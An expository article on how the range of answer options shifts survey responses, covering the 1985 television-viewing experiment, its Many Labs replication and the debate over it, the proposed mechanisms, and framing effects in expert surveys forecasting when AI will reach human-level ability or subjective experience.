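# Response-scale effects: how the answers on offer change what people report, from TV viewing to AI surveys

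## How much does the range of answer options change what people report?

A closed survey question comes with a response scale, the set of answer options the respondent must choose from, such as a list of time ranges or a row of percentages. Experiments since the 1980s show that these options also change the answer, although survey designers have usually treated the scale as a place to record an answer the respondent already has. A response-scale effect is a change in what people report that comes only from the range of the options. These effects matter to anyone who reads survey percentages as facts about behaviour or belief. Related effects appear in surveys that ask AI researchers and the public when machines will reach some level of ability, where the form of the question has moved some answers by decades and left others unchanged.

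In the standard demonstration, conducted in Germany in 1983 and reported in *Response scales*, Schwarz, Hippler, Deutsch and Strack (1985) asked 132 people aged 18 or over how much television they watched a day. Everyone got the same question with six answer options, but there were two sets of options. The low-range scale divided small amounts finely and had one option for everything above two and a half hours. The high-range scale had one option for everything up to two and a half hours and divided larger amounts finely. The researchers assigned people to the scales at random, so the two groups should have watched about the same amount of television, and any gap in their answers too big to be due to chance has to come from the options.

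Two of the four researchers, Schwarz and Hippler (1990), in *Response alternatives*, later printed the full distribution of answers:

| Low-range scale | Chose it | High-range scale | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to ½ hour | 7.4% | Up to 2½ hours | 62.5% |
| ½ to 1 hour | 17.7% | 2½ to 3 hours | 23.4% |
| 1 to 1½ hours | 26.5% | 3 to 3½ hours | 7.8% |
| 1½ to 2 hours | 14.7% | 3½ to 4 hours | 4.7% |
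| 2 to 2½ hours | 17.7% | 4 to 4½ hours | 1.6% |
| More than 2½ hours | 16.2% | More than 4½ hours | 0.0% |

The scales can be compared fairly only at two and a half hours, the one boundary they share. On the low-range scale, only the last option is above that boundary, and 16.2% of people chose it. On the high-range scale, all but the first option are above it, and 37.5% chose one of those five. The share of people reporting more than two and a half hours a day was more than twice as high on the high-range scale, although the question was the same.

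People read the labels, but the range of options also affected what some of them reported. If they had known their viewing time and simply looked for the matching box, the two shares would have agreed, apart from chance differences. Instead, about a fifth of the high-range group, on balance, reported an amount that they would not have reported on the other version. If people had ignored the labels and picked a comfortable position on the list, the two columns would look alike, but 62.5% of the high-range group chose the first option, compared with 7.4% of the other group.

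Nobody measured how much television these people watched, so the experiment can't show which version produced more accurate answers. It also doesn't show how many hours the answers shifted by, because most of the high-range group chose the same option, which covered zero to two and a half hours.

### The size of the effect

Researchers convert this gap to Cohen's d so they can compare it with gaps in other experiments. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely individuals differ. As a rule of thumb, Cohen called a d of 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

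The outcome here is a yes or no, above two and a half hours or not, so the route to d goes through counts. The published table has only percentages, and the counts that follow are a reconstruction. Groups of 68 and 64 people reproduce every percentage to within a tenth of a point, which puts 11 of 68 people above the boundary on the low-range scale and 24 of 64 on the high-range scale. Had the version made no difference, those 35 people would have split about 18 to 17. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared gaps between actual and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. For a table of two rows and two columns it reduces to:

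χ² = 132 × (11 × 40 − 57 × 24)² / (68 × 64 × 35 × 97) ≈ 7.69

Luck alone would yield a value that high about once in 180 tries. Dividing by the number of people and taking the square root gives r, the correlation between the version people saw and the answer they gave:

r = √(7.69 / 132) ≈ 0.241

The usual conversion then gives:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.483 / 0.970 ≈ 0.50

As a quick check, we can score each person 1 or 0. The two groups then differ by 0.213, and the standard deviation within the groups is about 0.43, so the ratio is again just under 0.5.

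### Thirty-six more samples

The original sample of 132 was small, so the estimate of d is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15, almost no effect, to 0.84, a large one. Three decades later, a project now known as Many Labs 1 ran a much larger test. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports the results from 36 samples, with 6,344 participants in total, who all completed the same short set of tests of thirteen published effects. Twenty-five samples were American and eleven came from other countries. Twenty-seven were tested in a laboratory and nine online. Everyone used the same web-based procedure, in one of seven languages. The television question used the same hour ranges as the German version of 1983.

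Klein and colleagues collected 5,899 answers and found a pooled effect of d = 0.49, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.40 to 0.58. When they weighted each sample equally, the effect was 0.51. Few of the thirteen effects they tested matched the original result so closely. The classic framing effect, in which people gamble more when a choice mentions deaths instead of lives saved, fell from 1.13 to 0.60. The effect of imagining a friendly contact on reducing prejudice fell from 0.86 to 0.13, and two priming effects disappeared.

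The television effect was statistically significant in 24 of 36 samples (67%), and no sample showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. This is about what a real effect of this size should produce in groups this small. The median site had 103 people. With 100 people in two equal groups, estimates of d have a standard error of roughly √(4/100) = 0.2, so an estimate is significant at the usual 5% level only if it exceeds 1.96 × 0.2, or about 0.39. If the true value is 0.5, that threshold is 0.54 standard errors below it, and about three samples in ten will miss the threshold by chance. The same calculation for each of the 36 sites at its own size, allowing for the 7% of participants missing from this item, gives an expected 25 or 26 significant results, close to the 24 observed.

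The effect also varied little from place to place. Cochran's Q compares the spread of the estimates with the spread that sampling error alone would cause. For 36 samples, sampling error alone should give a Q of around 35, and the actual figure was 36.02 (p = .42). American samples did not differ significantly from the others (p = .69), nor did laboratory samples from online ones (p = .88). Some other effects in the battery did vary by place. For instance, a quotation's supposed author swayed Americans more than it swayed people elsewhere. Small differences between sites in the response-scale effect are still possible, because Q is not very sensitive to modest variation and the estimated share of the spread that sampling error leaves unexplained was 0.19, not zero, but large differences are unlikely.

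### Two hours a day or five

Two of the original researchers, Schwarz and Strack, objected to the replication even though it had supported their finding. In *Does Merely Going Through the Same Moves Make for a "Direct" Replication?* (2014), they argued that the project had copied the numbers on the scales but not the principle behind them. German viewers in the early 1980s averaged slightly more than two hours a day, so the researchers had put the boundary shared by the two scales close to that average. One scale covered the range below the boundary and the other the range above, and both looked plausible. Plausibility matters in their theory because respondents treat the options as information about what is usual.

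In the United States in early 2013, average viewing was just over five hours a day, according to Nielsen. Even the top option of the same high-range scale, "more than 4½ hours", starts below that average, so by this measure the American participants saw two low-range scales, one lower than the other. Nobody knew how well the options fitted the samples from other countries. If the fit varied between samples, so did the treatment, which is a problem for a project meant to compare effect sizes across samples.

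Schwarz and Strack had already suggested building new scales around the participants' own viewing habits when they wrote to Richard Klein in May 2013, after his team asked for the original materials. They also described a more informative two-by-two experiment, which would cross the range of the options (low or high) with the basis for the scales (German viewing in 1983 or the viewing of the 2013 sample). The four versions of the question would give two estimates of the response-scale effect, one for each basis. These estimates should differ only if the fit between the scale and participants' viewing habits matters.

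The replicators replied in *Theory Building Through Replication*. They had left the television scales alone, but they were not copying blindly. They had updated other items whose references no longer worked, for example by replacing a quotation credited to Lenin with one credited to Osama bin Laden. Most of their samples consisted mainly of college students. Americans aged 18 to 24 watched about three hours of television a day in 2013, and the replicators surmised that students watched less, so the German scales might suit them rather well. A serious misfit should also have weakened the effect or made it vary between samples. Instead, the effect was 0.51, compared with 0.50 in the original study, and it varied between samples no more than sampling error would explain.

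The reply is more convincing about the results than about the audience. Most of the samples were made up of students, but two of the largest were not. One was 1,000 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and the other was 1,329 volunteers at Project Implicit, a research website. Together they made up 37% of all participants. *Data from investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) gives a mean age of 25.98, which suggests that participants were young but doesn't show how much television they watched. The replicators' own wording makes clear that the figure for students was a guess.

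The effect was similar in size across samples, which is hard to explain if its size depends on how well the answer options fit people's real viewing habits. Groups with different habits should then have shown different effects, and it would be surprising if student pools in Florida, Prague and Kuala Lumpur, together with thousands of adults on the internet, all watched the same amount. The replicators allowed that their participants may have watched about as much as the Germans of 1983, or that the effect may not depend on a close match between the scale and real behaviour. Schwarz and Strack are right that a single pair of scales can't separate these possibilities. The replication therefore establishes that these particular options shift answers by about half a standard deviation in a wide range of mostly young, mostly Western samples. Whether better-fitting options would shift them more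 is still open.

The two-by-two design could settle it, but it needs more people than one might expect. Schwarz and Strack thought that several of the planned samples were large enough on their own. With the 1,000 people from Mechanical Turk, 250 to a version, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.35 between the two estimates of d. With all 5,899 answers, it would have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.15.

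No published study appears to have used the two-by-two design. As of August 2026, the *Response Scales* entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications listed only one replication of the 1985 study, Many Labs 1. The atlas is incomplete, so a study using the design could be missing from it. For example, it omits *Design of Web Questionnaires* (2006), in which Toepoel, Vis and colleagues asked a Dutch panel the television question years before Many Labs did.

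### One question or many

Another concern about Many Labs 1 is that all 36 samples answered the same question about the same behaviour, and adding more samples would not fix that. Monin and Oppenheimer raised this concern about the whole project in *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, even though their own effect had replicated well. In their experiment, people imagine walking into a room and seeing a man roll three dice. They suppose he has been rolling for longer if he rolls three sixes than if he rolls two sixes and a three. Thirty of the 36 samples showed this effect. But no site tried other rolls, a lottery or a horse race, so, as Monin and Oppenheimer pointed out, the results support a conclusion only about those particular dice rolls.

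They had met the same problem in their own work and had tested 16 situations in one laboratory to address it. The effect was stronger in some situations and absent in others, but present overall. They found this more convincing than testing two scenarios in 36 laboratories. By their count, nine of the other effects in the battery, including the one from the television question, rested on a single scenario or set of materials. Repeating a question in many places tests how far the result holds across people, but not how far it holds across different questions.

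Schwarz and Strack refer to several dozen earlier experiments in which people reported more of a behaviour on scales with higher options. A recent experiment allows a direct comparison of the size of the effect. *The choice of response alternatives in COVID-19 social science surveys* (Wright, Wolff and colleagues, 2022) reports how American adults recruited on Mechanical Turk in May 2021 answered questions about washing their hands and using sanitiser. The analysis covers 641 of them. Half saw low-range scales and half saw high-range scales, again assigned at random. For hand washing, the low-range options ran from "never" to "7 or more" times and the high-range options from "3 or less" to "more than twenty", so the shares reporting seven or more can be compared. The scales for the other two questions also share a boundary that allows this comparison. The last column below applies the formula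 used for the 1985 data to the rounded shares.

| Behaviour | Low-range scale | High-range scale | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches more than 2½ hours of television a day (1985) | 16.2% | 37.5% | 0.5 |
| Washes hands seven or more times | 42% | 68% | 0.5 |
| Washes for 20 seconds or longer | 65% | 83% | 0.4 |
| Uses sanitiser seven or more times a day | 17% | 37% | 0.5 |

All three moved in the expected direction, and by about as much as television viewing had. This is somewhat reassuring, but three hygiene questions put to the same people during a pandemic are not a broad sample of human behaviour. Still, a survey measuring how many Americans washed their hands often enough would have got 42% or 68% depending on the range of answers it offered, a choice its designers may hardly have noticed making.

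In the broader Dutch study, Toepoel and colleagues asked 2,393 members of a representative national panel four questions online: how many hours of television they watched a day, how many times a year they visited the hairdresser, how many birthday parties they attended a year, and how many days a year they spent away on holiday. They chose these activities to differ in how regular and how memorable they are. Each person got a low-range scale, a high-range scale or an empty box to fill in, which served as a benchmark with no suggested range. The scales had strong effects, but these were larger when people had to estimate, as with television, than when they could recall the answer directly, as with days away on holiday.

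## Why do people take information from the answer options?

Norbert Schwarz, one of the original researchers, developed an explanation of response-scale effects that centers on the difference between recalling an answer and estimating one. In his account, people use the answer options to form an estimate when they remember too little to answer from memory.

Schwarz (1988) argues in *Assessing frequency reports of mundane behaviors* that hardly anyone works out how much television they watch by recalling each evening and adding up the hours. Evenings in front of the television are much alike, and they blend into a general impression with no dates or totals attached. So people estimate, using fragments of memory and whatever other information is at hand. The estimates can be rough. In an experiment on eating out that Schwarz describes, people reported an average of 13.7 restaurant visits when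 asked about the past month, but only seven to nine a month when asked about the past three. Of those asked about one month, 62% said they had tried to remember particular occasions, compared with 32% of those asked a general question about three months.

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation follow a cooperative principle: speakers try to be relevant and informative, and listeners interpret them on that assumption. Schwarz and Hippler extend this to questionnaires. Respondents assume that the researcher chose the options for a reason, presumably from knowing how much television people watch. They therefore take the middle of the scale as typical and the ends as unusual, and use this as a frame of reference for their own answer. Someone who feels like an average viewer looks for an answer near the middle, and someone who feels like a light viewer looks lower down.

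There is direct evidence that people infer what is typical from the answer options. In the 1985 experiment, Schwarz and colleagues found that the low-range group also gave a lower estimate of how much television people watch on average. But the options only influence answers and don't determine them. Just 12.5% of the people who saw the high-range scale chose one of its two middle options, which covered three to four hours. Most of the others evidently knew enough about their own viewing to rule those options out.

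### Comparing oneself with others

People can also judge themselves against what the answer options suggest is usual. The low-range group of 1985 rated television as more important in their lives than the high-range group did, although they had just reported watching less of it. This makes sense if they had ticked a box near the high end of the scale and concluded that they watched more than most people. In a second experiment, with 79 employees, the low-range group was less satisfied with the variety of its leisure activities, even when several other questions came between the television question and the one about leisure.

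Schwarz points out that better-fitting options would not remove this problem. People normally compare their lives with those of various friends, colleagues and relatives. A response scale gives all respondents the same standard of comparison, so their answers to later questions may differ from those of people who never saw it.

Answer options can also influence people who read someone else's answers. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1988), in *Response scales as frames of reference*, tested 67 hospital doctors and 80 first-year medical students in Sweden. Each of them read reports from invented patients, who had each ticked a box to show how often they had a particular symptom. One patient lacked energy "about twice a week". This was the second-highest option on the low-range scale, which started at less than once a month, but the second-lowest on the high-range scale, which went up to more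 than once a day.

The doctors rated the severity of this symptom at 4.1 out of 10 when they saw the low-range scale and 2.3 when they saw the high-range scale. The students rated it at 5.4 and 2.9. All six symptoms seemed more severe with the low-range scale, and the difference was statistically significant for five of them. For three symptoms, people who saw the low-range scale also thought the patient had a significantly greater need to consult a doctor.

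The scale influenced the doctors' ratings as much as the students', even though the doctors had worked for 8.5 years on average and the researchers had expected medical experience to protect against the effect. Experience did help with diagnosis. For three symptoms, students more often guessed a psychological cause when the tick was on the high-range scale, while the doctors' guesses did not depend on the scale. In a real consultation, a doctor would also have the patient's history and other symptoms, which should weaken the effect. The experiment is closest to screening a pile of symptom checklists.

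### Working out what the question means

Many survey questions are vaguer than one about hours of television, and people may use the answer options to work out what they mean. In *The range of response alternatives may determine the meaning of the question*, Schwarz, Strack, Müller and Chassein (1988) asked 85 adults how often they felt "really annoyed". The low-range scale ran from less than once a year to more than once every three months, and the high-range scale from less than twice a week to several times a day. Afterwards, people who had used the low-range scale gave more extreme examples of annoying situations than those who had used the high-range scale. Respondents apparently reasoned that nobody has a serious row several times a day, so the high-range scale must be about small irritations and the low-range scale about large ones. If so, the two groups answered different questions,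 and their frequencies can't be compared.

The numbers printed beside the options can have a similar effect. For *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991), interviewers asked 1,032 German adults to rate their success in life on a ladder with eleven rungs, from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". Some saw rungs numbered from 0 to 10, others from −5 to +5. On the 0 to 10 ladder, 34% chose one of the six lowest rungs, compared with 13% on the other. Both ladders had the same number of rungs and the same labels, so this is not a response-scale effect in the strict sense. The researchers' explanation is that people take "not at all successful" to mean an absence of achievements when it appears next to a 0, but failure when it appears next to a −5.

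The effect also appears when people judge somebody else, so it probably isn't just that they dislike giving themselves a negative number. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 101 students, ratings of the students' parents were also higher on the −5 to +5 version. Another test was small, with 22 students, but they were judging somebody else's health and had no image of their own to protect. They read that this person had chosen the second-lowest point on a scale of satisfaction with their health. Students who saw this point labelled −4 guessed that the person had visited a doctor 2.2 times in the past month, compared with 1.0 time when the label was 1.

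### When memory is poor

If people rely on the options because they can't remember, the effect should be larger when they report on someone they know less well than themselves. Schwarz and Bienias (1987), in *What mediates the impact of response alternatives on behavioral reports?*, tested this with 142 students at the University of Illinois. Each student estimated weekly TV viewing for one person: themselves, a close friend or a typical student at the university. Both scales had a boundary at ten hours, and the table gives the share of answers above it.

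| Whose viewing | Low-range scale | High-range scale | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 12% | 44% | 32 points |
| A close friend's | 14% | 51% | 37 points |
| A typical student's | 13% | 71% | 58 points |

Most students had picked their room-mate as the friend, which may be why the first two rows are so similar. In a second experiment, 80 male students reported how many glasses of beer they or a friend usually drank on a visit to a bar. The gap between the scales was 15 percentage points for their own drinking and 45 for the friend's.

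These gaps are in the predicted order, but the statistical support is thin. The test of whether the effect grows for other people gave z = 0.91 for television and z = 1.45 for beer, where z is the distance from no difference in standard errors. Neither is significant alone. Schwarz and Bienias therefore combined the two experiments:

z = (0.91 + 1.45) / √2 ≈ 1.67

This result passes the usual 5% threshold only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a probability of nearly 10%.

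A third experiment, with 147 students, used a personality questionnaire to compare people who pay a lot of attention to their own behaviour and feelings with people who pay less. The more attentive people should have more to remember. Among them, 17% reported more than ten hours a week on the low-range scale and 31% on the high-range scale. Among the less attentive, the figures were 13% and 51%. Here too, the difference in the scale's effect between the two groups is significant only in a one-sided test (z = 1.69).

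Conversely, the effect should shrink when people can refresh their memories. Schwarz and Hippler write that it disappears when respondents first browse through a television programme guide. They mention this only in passing and give no figures, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence is.

The Dutch panel is a much larger test. The table shows the share of people who reported more than the boundary amount for each activity. Toepoel and colleagues expected the effect to shrink from the first activity to the last, because the later ones are easier to recall.

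| Reported amount | Low-range scale | High-range scale | Empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2½ hours of television a day | 22.0% | 53.6% | 52.1% |
| More than 17 birthday parties a year | 25.6% | 44.6% | 39.4% |
| More than 9 visits to the hairdresser a year | 15.3% | 27.9% | 18.5% |
| More than 17 days on holiday a year | 46.1% | 53.4% | 50.2% |

The gap between the scales falls from 32 points for television to 7 for holidays. Comparing activities is risky because some scales may fit people's behaviour better than others. However, the questions about birthday parties and holidays used the same numbers, and the gap was still 19 points for parties and 7 for holidays. Part of that difference could arise because days on holiday vary more from person to person, so fewer people are close enough to the boundary for a small shift to move them across it.

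Toepoel and colleagues also found that the answer options affected reports of television viewing more among people who said they did not much enjoy thinking. For visits to the hairdresser, the effect was about the same whether or not people said they enjoyed thinking. The effect had no clear relationship with education for any of the questions.

Calculation can also make a question difficult. In *Asking difficult questions*, Bless, Bohner and colleagues (1992) asked 133 people about five activities, including watching television, drinking coffee and buying clothes. Some reported an amount or frequency, such as hours of television on a weekday. Others worked out a proportion, such as the percentage of their leisure time spent watching television. Remembering is equally hard in both cases, but the proportion takes more calculation. The average gap between low-range and high-range scales was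 about 14 percentage points for amounts and 48 for proportions.

Some of that increase may come from the scales themselves, because the high-range television scale offered a wider range of high answers in percentages than in hours. It ended at 2.6 times the shared boundary in percentages and 1.8 times in hours. The experiment also found almost no effect when people reported television in hours, with 10% above the boundary on the high-range scale and 9% on the low-range scale. This could easily be chance, since each group had only about 33 people and the effect appeared consistently in Many Labs 1.

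### Other explanations

Survey researchers have long accepted that answer options distort responses when they omit what a person wants to say. Schwarz and Hippler call this "question constraint". It matters for opinion questions, where people rarely mention a view that isn't listed. It can't explain the television result, because both scales covered every amount of viewing and everyone had a correct box to tick.

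Perhaps people know how much they watch but avoid the boxes at the extreme end of the list because they want to look normal. The survey researchers Norman Bradburn and Catalina Danis suggested this in 1984, after people reported more drinking on open questions than on closed ones. If they were right, the effect should be strongest when people describe themselves, because people have less reason to protect the image of a friend or a typical student. But Schwarz and Bienias found larger gaps between the scales when people described others, including in the experiment on beer. In their third experiment, they also measured how much each student cared about other people's opinions. The gap was 27 points among those who cared more and 26 among those who cared less.

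That is good evidence that the wish to look normal isn't the main cause, at least for harmless habits and anonymous questionnaires. The result might differ when an interviewer asks about drug use face to face, and Schwarz accepts that embarrassment could add to the effect there.

Anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to a starting number, is harder to rule out. Toepoel and colleagues describe their results as anchoring. A person who has just read "4½ hours" might settle on a higher figure without inferring anything about what the researcher knows or what other people do. Anchoring would also have a larger effect when memory is poor, so most of the experiments above fit either explanation.

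Anchoring explains the comparative judgments less well. The doctors had no frequency to estimate, because the patient's answer was in front of them, yet the scale changed how serious they thought it was. The low-range group of 1985 reported watching less television and then called it more important, which makes little sense unless they had formed an idea of how much other people watch. So people do infer what is usual from the options, but a simple pull towards the printed numbers may well also shift the hours they report. Researchers could separate the two effects by telling respondents that a computer had picked the ranges at random. Respondents would then have no reason to treat the middle as typical, but the numbers could still act as anchors.

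### Which answers are closer to the truth?

None of these experiments measured what people actually did. The answers that the Dutch panel wrote in the empty box were closest to those on the high-range scale for television, but to those on the low-range scale for visits to the hairdresser. In the third experiment by Schwarz and Bienias, answers to an open question fell between those on the two scales. But open answers are estimates too. Schwarz notes that many researchers know that people forget things, and so assume that higher reports of everyday behaviour are more accurate.

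Online behaviour leaves records that researchers can use to check what people report. *How Well Do People Report Time Spent on Facebook?* (Ernala, Burke and colleagues, 2020) compared answers to ten common survey questions with Facebook's server logs for 49,934 people in 15 countries. Answers to the best question correlated at 0.42 with actual use, so they accounted for about 18% of the variation between people. People also overestimated the time they spent on the site, so for this behaviour a higher report isn't more likely to be accurate.

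The study can't show how much of the error comes from the range of the options. According to Georgia Tech, where Ernala worked, some questions were open and others multiple-choice, and some asked about visits and others about total time, so format and content varied together. A correlation would also miss much of a response-scale effect. If a high-range scale added twenty minutes to everyone's answer, it would make the average wrong without changing the correlation with the logs. Pankowska, Bach and colleagues (2024) warn in *Measuring Facebook use* that researchers often treat logs as free of error when they are not.

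Schwarz and Bienias recommend open questions for routine behaviour. The usual objection is that the answers have to be sorted into categories, but numerical answers need little sorting. An open question removes the influence of the answer range, though not the errors of memory and estimation found in the Facebook data. Other researchers have nonetheless adopted as best practice a closed question from the Facebook study, which asks about daily use over the past week and has "less than ten minutes" as its lowest option.

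The two recommendations are compatible because they serve different purposes. A closed question may be good enough for telling heavy users from light ones, provided everyone sees the same scale. It is a poor basis for claims about how many hours people spend or what share exceed some limit, since those figures can depend on the range. Comparisons between groups can also be misleading. Researchers can use a small trial to fit the options to typical behaviour, but such trials include few people with extreme habits. Schwarz warns that if people with extreme habits also take the middle of the scale as typical and adjust their answers towards it, the survey will understate how much they differ from everyone else.

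## Do AI researchers give later dates when asked about fixed years than about fixed probabilities?

In the largest survey of AI researchers, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), respondents gave dates twice as far away when asked about fixed years as when asked about fixed probabilities. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023, sending it to people who had recently published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 results and was published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025. That round had 2,778 respondents, 15% of the people the invitation reached.

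One question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Each respondent then received one of two framings at random. Under the fixed-probabilities framing, 875 people estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to have a small chance (10%), an even chance (50%) and a high chance (90%) of being feasible. Under the fixed-years framing, 837 people estimated the chance that HLMI would be feasible within the next 10, 20 and 40 years. Both groups typed numbers into empty boxes.

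A forecaster with a settled view has a single curve, F(t), for the probability that HLMI arrives within t years. In the fixed-years framing, the forecaster is given t and reports F(t). In the fixed-probabilities framing, the forecaster is given a probability p and reports the t at which F(t) = p. Someone who thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "50%" when asked about 20 years and "20 years" when asked about 50%. People's curves differ, but random assignment should give both groups a similar mix, and so a similar average curve.

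The average forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities group and after 34 years in the fixed-years group. If both groups had the same average forecast, the fixed-years group would have put the chance of HLMI within 20 years above 50%, but its average answer was 35%.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the raw answers, and the gap is just as clear there. The table below gives the medians, rearranged so that both columns show years.

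| Chance of HLMI | Fixed-probabilities framing | Fixed-years framing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| 30% | not asked | 20 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 40 years |
| 90% | 50 years | beyond the years offered |

Medians suit this comparison because taking the median of a group's years gives the same curve as taking the median of its probabilities. At both probability levels that can be compared, the fixed-years group's median date is twice as far in the future as the fixed-probabilities group's.

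The gap found for HLMI also appears in forecasts of when machines could do a retail salesperson's job. When asked about fixed years, respondents gave a median chance of 50% by 2043. When asked about fixed probabilities, only about 15% expected the chance to reach 50% in 2043 or later.

Grace and colleagues also found later forecasts under fixed years in 2016 and 2022. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median date for an even chance of HLMI was 2057 when researchers were asked about fixed probabilities, and 2061 in the forecast that combined both framings. The gap between the framings is larger than those four years, because the combined forecast includes the fixed-probabilities answers. AI Impacts singled out the 2057 figure because earlier surveys had also asked about fixed probabilities, which made it the fairer comparison.

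Comparisons over time are safer when the framing stays the same. The combined forecast for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, a smaller change than the 17-year gap between the two framings. But the fixed-probabilities answers alone also moved about 12 years earlier, so researchers really did expect HLMI sooner than before.

### From two framings to one date

The much-quoted year 2047 comes from combining the two groups. Grace and colleagues first turned each person's three answers into a full curve, using the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. For each person they chose the k and θ that made this sum as small as possible:

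Σ (pᵢ − F(tᵢ; k, θ))²

Here tᵢ and pᵢ are the year and probability in each of the three answers. The analysts then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The average of about 1,700 curves reaches 50% after 24 years, in 2047, a date that neither group gave.

Adamczewski examined how much these choices matter. A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points, and he judged the fit extremely poor for more than 15% of the answers. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance by 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Yet when he substituted curves that pass through all three points, the overall forecast hardly changed. As a rough check, a straight line between the fixed-years group's average raw answers, 34.7% at 20 years and 54.6% at 40, crosses 50% at about 35 years, only one year from the published figure.

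How the curves are combined matters more. The median curve starts lower and ends higher than the average curve, so it gives less probability to very early or very late arrival. Using medians instead of averages moves the 50% point only a little, from 17 years to 20 under fixed probabilities and from 34 to 40 under fixed years. Switching from fixed probabilities to fixed years moves it later by 17 to 20 years.

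Averaging the years themselves would be uninformative. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100,000,000 years, so the average time to a 90% chance of HLMI is about 457,000 years. About four "never" answers out of 875 would be enough to produce that average.

### A survey that found no difference

The contrary case comes from Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 AI researchers, drawn from the same publication venues as ESPAI, and 825 American adults. They asked when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from a point of view of its own. They too used both framings, and these were the median answers:

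| Question | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such a system exists now (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year the chance reaches 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year the chance reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year the chance reaches 90% | 2100 | 2075 |

They fitted a curve to each person's answers, found the year at which it reached 50%, and compared the fixed-year and fixed-probability framings with a rank test. The difference was not significant (p = .882).

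The test almost certainly pooled the researchers and the public. When two groups don't differ, its statistic, W, should be about half the product of their sizes. The reported W was 154,202, so the product was about 308,000, which requires at least 1,110 people in total, more than either sample had. A test of that size would usually detect a fairly small overall difference, but the public's answers could dilute a gap that existed only among the AI researchers.

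The raw medians also agree less well than the p-value suggests. For 2100, researchers gave a 70% chance under fixed years, but under fixed probabilities they had reached 90% by then. The public's answers were further apart, at 60% for 2100 under fixed years and 90% by 2075 under fixed probabilities. The difference is reversed for 2034, for which researchers gave 25% under fixed years, while a straight line between their fixed-probabilities answers for 2030 and 2050 gives about 18%.

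So the fixed-years answers rise more slowly over the century, and the test compared the framings only at 50%. Nobody in the fixed-years group gave a probability for any date between 2034 and 2100. For a typical respondent the 50% point falls inside that gap, so it has to be estimated from the fitted curve. A straight line between the researchers' two medians would put it at about 2071, which is not far from twice as distant as 2050. A curve that rises quickly and then flattens would put it earlier, perhaps before 2060. The test was therefore rather insensitive, and I would not treat its failure to find the ESPAI gap as good evidence that the gap was absent.

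The design also differed from ESPAI's in other ways. The fixed-years questions asked first about the present, when few people thought AI with subjective experience was likely to exist, and then jumped to the end of the century. In the fixed-probabilities questions, respondents couldn't answer "never", which Dreksler and colleagues warn may have produced earlier dates. In a separate question, the median researcher put the chance that AI will never have subjective experience at 10%, and the median member of the public put it at 25%. Anyone who puts the chance of "never" above 10% can't consistently name a year in which the chance that such AI exists reaches 90%, but the question required one.

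### Why might the framings differ?

Only 7.6% of respondents to the 2023 ESPAI said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so most were presumably estimating on the spot, as people do when they report their television viewing. Adamczewski notes that one could call expert opinion on the matter "undefined or unstable". Estimating on the spot explains why the question's form can matter, but not why fixed years lead to later dates. ESPAI didn't test the reasons, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

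The years on offer may act as a frame of reference. Someone asked about 10, 20 and 40 years might assume that the survey's designers regard 10 years as early and 40 as late, and choose probabilities to match. But the years don't fully determine the answers, since the median chance respondents gave for 20 years was 50% for replacing retail salespeople, 30% for HLMI and 2% for automating every occupation.

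A direct test would copy the television experiment. One group would give probabilities for 5, 10 and 20 years, another would give them for 20, 40 and 80, and the researchers would compare the two groups' answers for 20 years. If respondents use the years offered as a frame of reference, the first group should give the higher probability. The existing survey rounds can't replace this experiment. The HLMI question offered 40 years where the questions about tasks and occupations offered 50, but that difference came from a mistake in an earlier survey, which the researchers kept for consistency, rather than from random assignment.

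Another possibility is that people avoid probabilities near 0% and 100%. This would make fixed-years answers too high for early dates and too low for late ones, which is roughly the pattern in the survey on subjective experience. It fits the HLMI answers poorly, because the fixed-years group gave a median of 10% at 10 years, while a straight line through the fixed-probabilities group's answers gives about 23%. Many respondents also used the extremes. More than a quarter said that machines were 100% certain to be able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2073.

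Some people may misread the fixed-years question. Its three probabilities are cumulative, so the chance within 20 years includes the chance within 10, but some people might divide 100% among the dates instead. Grace and colleagues removed answers from 206 people whose probabilities fell over time, which is impossible for cumulative probabilities. They also removed these people's answers to other questions if the three probabilities summed to 100%, which affected 67 people. Anyone who divided 100% among the dates but gave rising numbers every time stayed in the data, and their later probabilities would be too low. This could explain part of the gap, but not the difference at 10 years, because the first answer means the same thing on either reading.

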